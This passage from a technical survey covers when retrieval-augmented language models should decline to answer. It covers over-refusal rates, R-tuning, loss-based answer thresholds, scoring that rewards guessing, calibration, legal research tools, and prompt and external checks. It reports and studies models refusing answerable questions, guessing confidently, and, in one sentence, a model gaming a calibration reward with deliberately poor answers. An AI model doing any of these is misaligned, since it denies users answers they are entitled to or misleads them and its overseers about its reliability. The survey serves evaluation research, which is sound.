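The models differed much more on questions they should have answered. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually gave up on recognition questions after two or three tool calls, mostly without viewing an image, so they reported insufficient evidence before examining the available evidence. When they did answer, they typically made five to ten calls. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol recognised nearly all the cases where evidence really was missing, without giving up early on the other questions. GPT-6.1 Sol declined recognition questions over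 six times as often as GPT-6 Sol, so a team that upgrades its model needs to retest for both errors.

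## Over-refusal and the choice of a threshold for answering

A failed search can make a model decline a question that it would have answered correctly without searching. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured this with short factual questions. They first asked each question repeatedly without any passages, and classed the questions that the model usually got right as ones it should answer. They then added ten passages that a search had found similar to the question but that didn't help answer it. The results below are for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, tested in Chinese. Overall accuracy counts both correct answers and proper refusals.

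| Passages in the prompt | Declined, of the questions it should answer | Answered wrongly, of the same questions | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 21.7% | 42.7% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 1.3% | 86.3% |

One relevant passage among the ten was enough to bring over-refusal back to zero. This fits DeclineCraft, where retrieval made models decline fewer answerable questions because its search usually found the right passage. Irrelevant passages did more harm through wrong answers than through over-refusal. With ten of them, the model got fewer than one in five of these questions right, although it could usually answer them without any passages.

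Zhou and colleagues count a refusal as wrong if the model could have answered from memory. If the model were required to answer only from the retrieved sources, the same refusals would be correct, but the wrong answers would still be failures.

### What tuning does to over-refusal

One obvious way to teach a model to decline is to find the questions it gets wrong and train it to reply "I don't know" to them. This method is called R-tuning. The training examples contain no passages, so the model learns to decline according to what it remembers. Zhou and colleagues compared it with tuning that puts passages into the training prompts, in four versions:

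| Training | Over-refusal, ten irrelevant passages | All refusals, ten irrelevant passages | Overall accuracy, ten irrelevant passages | Overall accuracy, one relevant passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% | 36.3% | 29.0% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 71.7% | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| Irrelevant passages; decline if memory fails | 27.0% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| Relevant passages; always answer | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 82.7% |
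| Relevant and irrelevant passages; always answer | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 82.0% |
| Second and fourth kinds of tuning combined | 2.0% | 6.0% | 46.0% | 82.7% |

R-tuning nearly doubled over-refusal but still raised overall accuracy, because many of the new refusals replaced wrong answers. The two versions with no over-refusal scored that way only because they never declined to answer, which is unsurprising given that their training examples contained no refusals.

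The model that did best with irrelevant passages had been trained on such passages to decline only when it also couldn't answer from memory. But it did worst when a relevant passage was present, declining 17.1% of the questions it should have answered, while the untrained model declined none. Zhou and colleagues found that the tuned models tend to decline questions they can't answer from memory, even when a retrieved passage contains the answer. This is a serious fault in a RAG system, because its purpose is to supply information the model doesn't remember.

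### Checking first whether the model knows the answer

Their two-stage remedy partly sets aside the model's own refusals and estimates its uncertainty from outside, for example by sampling several replies and checking how much they disagree.

1. Measure the uncertainty without passages, U_LLM, and with passages, U_RALM. A low U_LLM suggests that the model knows the answer unaided. The difference ΔU = U_RALM − U_LLM shows whether the passages made it more or less certain. Together they decide whether the answer counts as known.
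2. Only if it counts as unknown, apply an ordinary cut-off and decline if the uncertainty is too high.

Zhou and colleagues chose the cut-offs by trying many combinations on a separate set of questions. They compared the method with a single cut-off for every question, again with ten irrelevant passages.

| Model | Over-refusal, single cut-off | Over-refusal, two stages | Overall accuracy, single cut-off | Overall accuracy, two stages |
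| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 77.0% | 28.2% | 43.7% | 52.3% |
| Tuned with irrelevant passages | 46.2% | 17.6% | 67.3% | 72.9% |
| Tuned with relevant passages | 24.3% | 10.6% | 68.3% | 69.7% |

The two-stage method did better in every row, mostly by reducing over-refusal. However, the test suits it unusually well, because the model should always ignore the ten irrelevant passages. The method also needs two sets of replies for each question. It is of little use to a system that answers from a private staff handbook, because the model has no relevant memory to fall back on. The model could well give the same plausible leave allowance in every sample without knowing anything about the company.

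### When an answer is worth the risk

Some models decline more readily than others, regardless of how well they detect missing evidence. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) told several small models to reply "unanswerable" when the passages lacked the answer. On one dataset, Gemma did so for 52.4% of the unanswerable questions and Llama 2 for only 2.8%. But Gemma also called 28.6% of the answerable questions unanswerable, compared with 0.7% for Llama 2, so much of its higher score came from a general tendency to decline. If models differ mainly in this tendency, that would also produce the correlation between missed and needless refusals that RefusalBench found.

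How ready a system should be to decline depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and a refusal scores zero. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which means p + pL > L, or

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

| Loss for a wrong answer (L) | Answer if the probability of being right exceeds |
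| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

The four-point penalty that Do Rosario and colleagues used therefore asks a system to be at least 80% sure.

An engineer can estimate L by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a correct one. If a correct answer about parental leave saves an employee ten minutes of asking HR, and a wrong one takes 90 minutes to put right, L is 9, and the system should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The estimate will be rough, and it should differ between questions, because a wrong answer about the canteen's opening hours does much less harm than one about notice periods.

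The rule applies when a refusal loses no points. If a refusal loses d points, perhaps because the user has to wait a day for a reply, the threshold falls to (L − d) ÷ (1 + L). With L = 3 and d = 0.5, the threshold is 62.5% instead of 75%.

In RAG, p also depends on the policy. Under a context-only policy, p is close to zero whenever the context is insufficient, so the system should refuse unless L is tiny.

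### Scoring that rewards guessing

If L is zero, as in ordinary accuracy scoring, the threshold is also zero and a system should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is a main reason invented answers persist.

Their argument has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A fact that follows no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from other facts, so even a model that imitates the text well will produce wrong birthdays. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

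The second part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Developers choose between models by their scores on well-known benchmarks. Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score. Retrieval doesn't change this, because a guess still has the higher expected score when the retrieved sources don't answer the question.

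OpenAI's summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of them, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but deducting about 0.04 points per error would reverse the order. Deducting a full point per error would put both models below zero, the score for declining every question.

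The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust. An instruction would tell it to answer only if it is more than t confident, where a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. This is the same rule solved for L. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2; it should be 3.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also added a safeguard: the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard prevented many errors but lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring,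 the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. When the stated penalty was zero, it picked the better of the two answers instead of declining.

The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard because they answered too many questions incorrectly, even though they had been told how sure they needed to be.

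**Replies to the argument.** The work that takes up these ideas mostly extends or qualifies them.

- *What counts as a fact.* *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which the first part of the argument builds on, has no notion of truth. A fact is whatever the source documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia. That is closer to faithfulness than to factual accuracy. The point doesn't touch the argument about scoring.
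- *Benchmarks aren't the only incentive.* *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing and adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers. Reward models trained on their judgments inherit the preference. Models used as judges also favour longer answers and can mark a fluent error as correct. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only some of the pressure to guess.
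- *Rewards can backfire.* Penalties can also be used in training, to reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards of this kind can lower accuracy, mainly on harder questions. Presumably the model can collect the reward for an accurate confidence by giving a poor answer and reporting that it is probably wrong.

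Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a test with stated penalties is less like real use. They also note that sorting replies into correct, wrong and declined leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

The mathematics of the scoring argument is hard to dispute. The claim that benchmark scores cause models to guess has weaker support, because the experiment shows which choice an accuracy score would favour but doesn't measure how much such scores influence developers. A team building its own RAG system can still avoid the problem by scoring its tests with a penalty for wrong answers that reflects the harm they would do in its application.

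### Selective accuracy against coverage

Each threshold corresponds to one point on a curve of selective accuracy against coverage. To draw the curve, an engineer has the system answer every test question and attach a confidence to each answer, then ranks the answers from most to least confident. The accuracy of the top 20% is the selective accuracy at 20% coverage. Repeating this for larger shares gives the rest of the curve, which usually slopes down because the added answers are less certain.

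The invented example below has 100 questions in five groups of 20, ranked by confidence.

| Coverage | Correct in the group just added | Selective accuracy | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 19 of 20 (95%) | 95% | 18 | 16 | **10** |
| 40% | 17 of 20 (85%) | 90% | 32 | **24** | 0 |
| 60% | 14 of 20 (70%) | 83% | **40** | 20 | −40 |
| 80% | 10 of 20 (50%) | 75% | **40** | 0 | −120 |
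| 100% | 4 of 20 (20%) | 64% | 28 | −44 | −260 |

The best score for each penalty, shown in bold, comes from following the rule. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, so the system should answer the groups at 95% and 85% and decline the others.

The 75% threshold applies to each group of questions separately, but it is easy to apply it by mistake to selective accuracy, which averages over all the answered questions. At 60% coverage, selective accuracy is 83%, but the score is lower than at 40% because answers in the third group are right only 70% of the time and lose points overall. A team that promises "at least 75% of our answers are correct" and raises coverage until it just meets that promise would reach 80% coverage and a score of zero.

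The curve also shows whether a system is better or only more cautious. Raising the threshold moves a system along its curve, while a better way of estimating confidence, such as Kamath and colleagues' second model, lifts the curve. Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the questions and got 46% of those right, while o4-mini answered 99% and got 24% of those right. Without the rest of each curve, nobody can tell how much of the difference in accuracy is due to caution.

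### Why the rule needs calibrated probabilities

Drawing the curve requires only that the confidences put the answers in a sensible order. The decision rule compares a confidence with a fixed number such as 75%, so it also requires the confidences to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time.

*CalibraRL* (2026), on training RAG models to express confidence, reports that accuracy tended to rise with confidence, so confidence was useful for ranking answers. But the model was overconfident, with an average gap of about 32 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Many wrong answers had a confidence above 80%, so a 75% threshold would have accepted all of those. The model also answered some questions correctly on another try after saying "I don't know", so its refusals didn't reliably show that it lacked the answer.

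In RAG, the error changes with what the search returns, which makes it harder to correct than a constant error. Zhou and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and always stating 50% confidence scores 0.25. They based the confidence on how many of 16 sampled answers agreed.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama, English questions | Qwen, Chinese questions |
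| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |

Irrelevant passages made the English confidence estimates clearly worse and the Chinese ones, already poor, slightly worse. The result depends on how the confidence is obtained. When the English model stated a confidence along with its answer, its score improved with irrelevant passages, falling from 0.445 to 0.139. These scores leave out refused questions, so the two conditions don't cover quite the same questions.

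The direction of the error matters more for choosing a threshold. With only irrelevant passages, the models became strongly overconfident. With one relevant passage, they were somewhat underconfident on most kinds of question. Answers given with 75% confidence can therefore be right far less than 75% of the time after a failed search, and more than 75% of the time after a successful one. A single threshold then lets through wrong answers when retrieval has failed and blocks good ones when it has worked. Suppose L is 3 and a system answers with 80% confidence, but such answers are right only half the time after a failed search. Each answer then loses one point on average, whereas it would gain 0.2 if the stated confidence were accurate.

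A threshold chosen on questions with good passages can't be trusted when the search fails. The test set needs questions both with and without good passages, in roughly the proportions found in real use. A check outside the model can then set the threshold from the measured error rate instead of the model's stated confidence.

### Legal research tools

Casetext, a legal research company whose technology Thomson Reuters acquired, had advertised that its assistant would answer from reliable sources or not at all. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three commercial RAG products in spring 2024. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't pick them to suit the results, and legally trained graders read every answer.

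They called an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They called it incomplete if the tool declined to answer, gave something irrelevant, or made correct claims without citing sources, so the incomplete rate is an upper limit on the refusal rate. The last column below shows hallucinated answers as a share of hallucinated and accurate answers combined.

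| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | about 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 17% | about 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Practical Law gave far fewer complete answers, and those it gave were much less reliable. Its many incomplete replies evidently didn't filter out the questions it was likely to get wrong. They probably don't reflect a high threshold for answering, either. Magesh and colleagues attribute them to the tool's document collection, and lowering the threshold wouldn't add the missing documents. The collection holds only practice articles by the company's own lawyers, while the other two tools they tested also search cases and statutes.

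Which of the two Thomson Reuters products is better depends on L, the number of correct answers that one wrong answer cancels out. Counting incomplete answers as zero, Westlaw's tool scores 41 − 33L per 100 questions and Practical Law scores 19 − 17L. Westlaw's tool scores higher until L reaches about 1.4, but by then both scores are below zero. Lexis+ AI stays above zero until L is about 3.8. For a lawyer who sets L at 9, none of the three tools was worth using on these questions unless the lawyer checks the answers.

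Some of the errors were missed refusals. Asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that another judge had decided. The link to the case worked, but the case did not support the answer. Length also contributed to errors, because a longer answer usually makes more claims that could be wrong. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Practical Law. If a system makes ten claims that are each 97% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 74%. A threshold for a whole answer is therefore much stricter on long answers than on short ones.

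The first version of the comparison left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) called it unfair to compare Lexis+ AI with Practical Law, a different kind of product. Magesh and colleagues report that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after the first results came out. Adding the tool answered the objection, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

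The rates are also old, and LLRX (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested earlier versions of the products. LLRX reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. Lawyers therefore still have to check what the newer tools produce, although one brief isn't enough to estimate how often those tools fail.

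## Instructing a model to decline

The easiest way to make a RAG system decline more often is to change its prompt. A team can try a new wording in minutes, without retraining or added software. Prompts work well for specifying what a model should do when evidence is missing, but much less well for getting it to detect the gap.

### A prompt for the contractor question

Suppose a user asks how much parental leave contractors get, and the search returns three handbook passages, on sick leave, employees' parental leave and contractors' invoices. Each row of the table adds one instruction to those above it, so the previous row shows the reply without that instruction. The replies are invented to illustrate what each instruction is for, and a real model may ignore an instruction or not need it.

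| Instruction added | Reply |
| --- | --- |
| None | "Contractors usually get no paid parental leave." |
| **Sources.** Use only the passages below. General knowledge may help you understand them but must not supply a missing fact. | "Contractors get 16 weeks of paid parental leave after one year of service." |
| **Support.** A passage supports an answer only if it is about the same people, place and time as the question. | "The company has no parental leave for contractors." |
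| **Quotation.** Before answering, copy the sentence that gives the answer, or the sentences from which it follows. If there are none, decline. | "I can't answer this question." |
| **Form of refusal.** When you decline, state what you looked for, what the passages contain, what is missing and who may know. | "I looked for parental leave for contractors. The passages I found give 16 weeks for employees after one year, but no rule for contractors. Your contract or the HR team may have the answer." |

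The sources line sets a context-only policy, so a system that may offer labelled guesses from memory would need different wording. The line stops the model from guessing based on what companies usually do, but the model can still apply the employees' rule to contractors. The support line rules that out. The model may then answer that contractors get no leave because the handbook doesn't mention it, which is a premise denial. The quotation line should prevent this, because no sentence in the passages rules out leave for contractors. It has to let the model quote several sentences, or the system would decline whenever it had to combine facts to get an answer, such as working out a person's age from two dates.

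Quoting also makes the reply easier to check. A simple program can confirm that the quoted sentence occurs in the passages, although it can't check whether the sentence supports the answer. But models don't reliably follow such rules. Miao and colleagues tested 13 models on company documents in EnterpriseRAG and found that they broke rules about handling evidence more often than rules about format or role, and did worst on citing sources and reporting gaps.

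Three more lines deal with other questions. These replies are also invented.

| Instruction | Question | Reply without it | Reply with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Partial evidence.** If the passages answer only part of the question, answer that part and name the rest. | How much parental leave do employees and contractors get? | "I can't answer this question." | "Employees get 16 weeks after one year of service. The passages I found give no figure for contractors." |
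| **Clarification.** If the answer depends on something the user can tell you, ask for it. | How much parental leave do I get? | "You get 16 weeks." | "Are you an employee, and have you worked here for at least a year?" |
| **Conflict.** If passages disagree and nothing shows which is current, report both. | How much parental leave do employees get? (two undated pages differ) | "Employees get 18 weeks." | "One page gives 16 weeks and another gives 18. Neither has a date, so please check with HR." |

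### What a useful refusal contains

A flat "I can't answer this question" is faithful, but the user can't do much with it. If the reply repeats what the system looked for, the user can see whether the system misread the question. Describing what it found shows how close the search came to an answer, and naming the missing fact helps the user decide what to ask next. If the reply also refers the user to a contact, the prompt should supply it, because a model that has to name one itself may invent a department.

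The prompt in DeclineCraft, the *Minecraft* test by Thakur and colleagues, gives models a set sentence for declining. It begins "The provided context does not contain the answer" and continues "I would need to know", followed by the missing information. When asked about copper horse armor, Gemma 4 31B completed the sentence well by adding that it would need to know whether the item exists.

A set sentence doesn't guarantee a proper refusal, because some models recited it and then denied the premise. In an example that Thakur and colleagues wrote for their automatic judge, the reply uses the set sentence and then adds that copper barrels "are not part of vanilla Minecraft". They point to Kim and colleagues' 2021 wording, "we could not verify that", which leaves open whether the thing exists. A prompt could require this directly: "If the passages don't mention something, don't conclude that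 it doesn't exist."

Software that handles the replies needs a clear signal that the system has declined. Park and Lee found that their models, mostly small ones from 2023 and 2024, identified missing answers better when told to reply "unanswerable" than when given a looser phrase such as "I don't know". That word is unhelpful to a user on its own, so it makes sense to ask the model for two fields, a fixed value for the software and an explanation for the user.

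### Declining, answering in part or asking

A refusal is the wrong reply if the user could supply the missing fact. In an example from *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026), someone asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The system finds the right clause and replies that yes, employees are entitled to it after two years of continuous service, but this person has worked there for only fourteen months. Baidya describes the reply as faithful to the document, but only the rule is. The document doesn't support the "yes", because the clause doesn't show how long the user has been employed.

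Baidya therefore gives the system three possible actions:

- **Answer** if nothing is missing.
- **Ask** if something is missing and the user could supply it.
- **Abstain** if something is missing and no reply from the user would help.

The model should abstain on the contractor question, since the user can't be expected to know the company's rule. If a user asks "Am I eligible for the pension plan?" and the plan depends on the type of employment and years of service, the model should ask the user for those details.

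A clarifying question adds a turn to the conversation, so it is often better to state the condition: "Employees with at least two years of continuous service are entitled to redundancy pay." This answers the question for anyone who knows their start date. Asking is more useful when there are many possible cases, or when the system needs the user's answer to run a better search. If the user asks two things and the passages cover only one, the system should give a partial answer, because a refusal or a clarifying question would leave out the information the passages do contain.

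When Baidya's system abstains, it also distinguishes between topics missing from the collection and topics covered without the needed detail. This helps the user, but a model that sees only a few passages can truthfully report only that the search found nothing on the topic.

Baidya described the three actions in a prompt to Mistral 7B, a small 2024 model, and it chose the right one for only 34% of 900 questions. The questions were split equally between the three actions, so guessing would have scored 33%. The model tried to answer about two-thirds of the questions, although only a third called for an answer. Larger and newer models may well do better, but defining these cases in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model can tell them apart.

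### Too many answers or too many refusals

Song and colleagues measured how much an instruction to refuse changes a model's behaviour. They gave models from 2023 and 2024 a default prompt and a version of it that told them to refuse when the documents didn't contain the answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions whose answers are lists of names. The documents supported an answer to 29.5% of the questions.

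| Model | Questions answered, default prompt | Questions answered, refusal prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 93.6% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.5% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4 | 87.7% | 73.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.9% | 69.8% |

The same kind of instruction made one model refuse everything and had no visible effect on another. Song and colleagues conclude that prompting is an unreliable way to teach models to refuse, because they become too sensitive to the wording.

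Unlike the small models, GPT-3.5 got better at choosing which questions to decline when given the instruction. Its grounded-refusal F1, which measures that choice, rose from 30 to 58 out of 100. Declining the same number of questions at random would have scored about 44. However, it still answered more than twice as many questions as the documents supported.

A more recent result shows that a stricter prompt can make a model decline many answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with their usual prompt and with a template that other researchers had written for a model trained to decline. The template alone raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 35.7% to 75.7%. But it also lowered the share of answerable questions the model attempted from about 98% (calculated from its published accuracy scores) to 75.9%. If 5 of every 100 users'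 questions were unanswerable, the template would add two correct refusals and about 21 refusals of answerable questions.

RefusalBench's context-only prompt likewise made models decline many answerable *Minecraft* questions, partly because they had often received the wrong passage. If a context-only instruction causes a lot of over-refusal, an engineer should check the retrieved passages before softening the wording, since a softer prompt would only make the model more likely to answer without evidence.

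### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, three small models with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. The study gave each model the same 1,000 questions, 500 from each of two public datasets, and varied the five passages supplied with each question, so any change in behaviour came from the passages.

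- **Supportive:** all five passages contain the answer.
- **Mixed:** three passages contain the answer, and two are on topic but don't.
- **Missing:** all five are on topic, but none contains the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage that had the answer now has a wrong one in its place, and the other four contain no answer.

In one misleading case, the question is who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The passage originally named Tami Lynn, and Setiawan's program replaced her name with Anne Archer's. The program could make a clean replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

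Setiawan compared three prompts. The baseline told models to answer only from the context. The second also told them to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information, and the third added an instruction to reason step by step about whether it did. The figures are averages over the three models and two datasets.

| Prompt | Answered, missing evidence | Answered, misleading evidence | Answered, supportive evidence | Needless refusals, mixed evidence |
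| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context only | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Plus instruction to abstain | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |

When evidence was missing, these small models declined almost every time, whereas the mostly larger models in DeclineCraft declined only 56.4% of the unanswerable questions after one search. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Setiawan's prompts don't let models use their memory, as DeclineCraft does, and they all require the model to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain". Even the baseline prompt therefore offered a way to decline, which may be why the explicit instruction improved on it so little. A required field is easy to add, although Setiawan didn't test the prompts without it.

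When all the passages were good, the instruction to abstain also made the models decline 378 questions that they had answered under the baseline prompt. About 205 of those answers had been wrong and 173 right, so on these questions the instruction is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 0.84 times as much harm as a right one does good. Most systems easily meet that condition.

The models had much more trouble with misleading evidence. Even with the instruction to abstain, Llama 3.1 answered 74.3% of the misleading questions from one dataset. Across all three models, 63% of the answers under that prompt repeated the planted error, and only 3% were correct. Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading question as a failure, including correct ones.

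That scoring is debatable, because the models that repeated the planted answer were following the prompt. It told them to use only the context, which named Anne Archer as the singer. The context was sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, and FaithEval would have marked "Anne Archer" as correct. The result still matters to anyone whose collection may contain errors, because an instruction to decline when information is missing does not protect against false information in the context.

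It isn't clear that different wording would help. Setiawan didn't test an instruction to question whether the passages were true. Mo and colleagues told models to be sceptical of altered medical trials, but this had only a limited effect. The model also has to be able to detect the error. One of the clumsier replacements in Setiawan's data makes a brewery Indonesia's opponent in a war, which a model could flag as implausible. It could detect a plausible wrong name only if it could already supply the right one.

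### Rules about gaps and rules about conflicts

Company prompts often contain many rules. Questions in EnterpriseRAG come with an average of 8.4 rules each, on matters such as the model's role, the format of the reply and what to do about missing or conflicting evidence. Miao and colleagues compared cases with and without explicit rules for handling evidence.

All 13 models recognised conflicts between documents significantly more often when the prompt had such rules. But when the documents lacked the answer, the rules made a significant difference for only 2 models. Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, was the best at declining. It declined in 42.7% of the cases with missing evidence, and the rules didn't improve its rate.

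Miao and colleagues suggest that a contradiction is easier for a model to act on than missing evidence because both statements are in the text. To recognise a gap, the model has to judge, without drawing on its own knowledge, that the text doesn't contain enough evidence. This is plausible, but they didn't assign the rules at random, so the cases with rules may have differed in other ways. The test for missing evidence was also smaller, with 226 cases compared with 306, so it could more easily have missed a modest benefit.

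Models also rarely follow every rule in a long prompt. On questions with noisy search results, the best model followed 83.8% of the individual rules, but only 26.8% of its replies followed all of them. Independent failures could explain this whole gap, because a model that follows each of 8.4 rules 83.8% of the time would follow them all in about 23% of its replies if the failures were independent. Miao and colleagues instead treat the gap as a sign that models struggle to combine rules. A team with a long prompt should measure how often the system follows the rule about declining, since an average over all the rules can hide frequent failures on that one.

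### Which failures a prompt can fix

A prompt can fix failures that occur because no one told the model the policy, such as whether it may answer from memory, whether a partial answer is acceptable, or whom the user should contact. Instructions also seem to work well for getting a model to report contradictions, and for stopping it from answering every question when the only cause is that the prompt never allowed it to decline.

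Prompt wording cannot supply a passage that the search missed or reveal that a plausible document is false. A harder problem arises when the model has the right instruction but fails to detect that the evidence is insufficient. Stricter wording may then produce more correct refusals, but it often makes the model refuse answerable questions too. If a new prompt increases both kinds of refusal, it has mostly made the system more cautious, and further rewording is unlikely to make the system better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

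## Adding a check outside the model

If rewording the prompt only makes a model more cautious, a separate program can decide whether to decline. In a system that searches once per question, this program can act before the model answers, while the model reads the passages, or after the model has answered.

| Point of the check | What it tests | Cost | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the answer | Whether the context is sufficient | One extra model call or a small local program | Blocks questions the model would have answered correctly |
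| While the model reads | Whether the model's internal activity looks as it does for unanswerable questions | Almost no computation, but requires access to the model's internals | The cut-off doesn't carry over to new kinds of question |
| After the answer | Whether the context supports each claim | A full answer, plus a check of every claim | Accepts claims that only resemble the evidence, or removes too much |

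An accurate check at any of these points would stop the reply "Contractors get 16 weeks". Only a check on the finished answer can catch errors that arise when the model misreads a sufficient context, such as giving the sick-leave figure for parental leave. The earlier checks save the computation needed to write an answer that the user will never see.

### Checking the context first

Chen and colleagues built RINSE, which scores whether the context is sufficient to answer a question. It is faster than any of the 12 models they tested, which took 92–855 milliseconds to write even a short answer. When they placed RINSE in front of those models to block questions whose context scored too low, the share of questions with insufficient context that got an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1%. The share of questions with sufficient context that got an answer also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

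The gain is modest, even though the scorer usually ranks a sufficient context above an insufficient one. Half the test questions had insufficient context, which makes the check look more useful than it would be where such questions are rarer. If only 5 of every 100 real questions had insufficient context, a check with the same rates would prevent fewer than one unsupported answer and block about seven others, some of which would have been wrong anyway.

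The check has the advantage of not depending on the model that writes the answers. Chen and colleagues argue that sufficiency is a property of the question and the passages, so a team can replace the model without rebuilding the check.

### Correct answers from insufficient context

The simplest rule is to decline whenever the check finds the context insufficient. This matches the policy of a system that may answer only from the context. If the system may also use the model's memory, the rule would block many correct answers, because the leading models that Joren and colleagues tested were right in 35–62% of cases where the context was insufficient. They found several explanations for these correct answers, grouped here by how the model could have reached them.

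| Explanation | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Memory alone | The model can answer the question without any passages |
| Memory fills a gap | The passages list the actresses in *Claudine's Return*, but not the role that one of them played in a television series |
| Inference | The passages describe *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* as a video game and name Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, and the model infers that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series |
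| Luck | The question has only two possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members |
| Error in the test | The rater wrongly labelled the context insufficient, or the grader wrongly marked the answer correct |

Joren and colleagues think memory explains most of the correct answers, but they don't report how common each explanation was. A model that guessed correctly between two bands, rather than relying on memory, has a fair chance of being wrong about the next pair.

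Declining in all these cases can still be better than having no check. If a model would be right in 35% of them, declining them all is better when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. If it would be right in 62%, a wrong answer has to do more than 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Most serious applications would meet the first threshold, and many would meet the second. But declining every case discards facts the model remembers well along with its guesses, and a second signal might separate them.

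### Selective generation

Joren and colleagues add the model's own confidence as that signal. Their method, selective generation, works as follows.

1. Obtain the model's confidence in its answer. For models with public weights, they sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge five times whether the answer was correct. This is expensive, so for commercial models they used a single prompt that requests the two likeliest answers with a probability for each, and kept the likelier one.
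2. Label the context 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if not. They used FLAMe, the smaller of their raters.
3. Take questions with known answers and fit a logistic regression, a simple formula that predicts from the two signals whether the model's answer is wrong.
4. For each new question, compute the score and decline if it falls below a chosen cut-off.

Written as the chance that the answer is right, the formula is

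score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × label))

where the fitting procedure chooses a, b and c. The invented example below uses a = −2, b = 3 and c = 1, with a cut-off of 65%.

| Model's confidence | Context | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | Sufficient | 80% | Answer |
| 80% | Insufficient | 60% | Decline |
| 95% | Insufficient | 70% | Answer |
| 40% | Sufficient | 55% | Decline |

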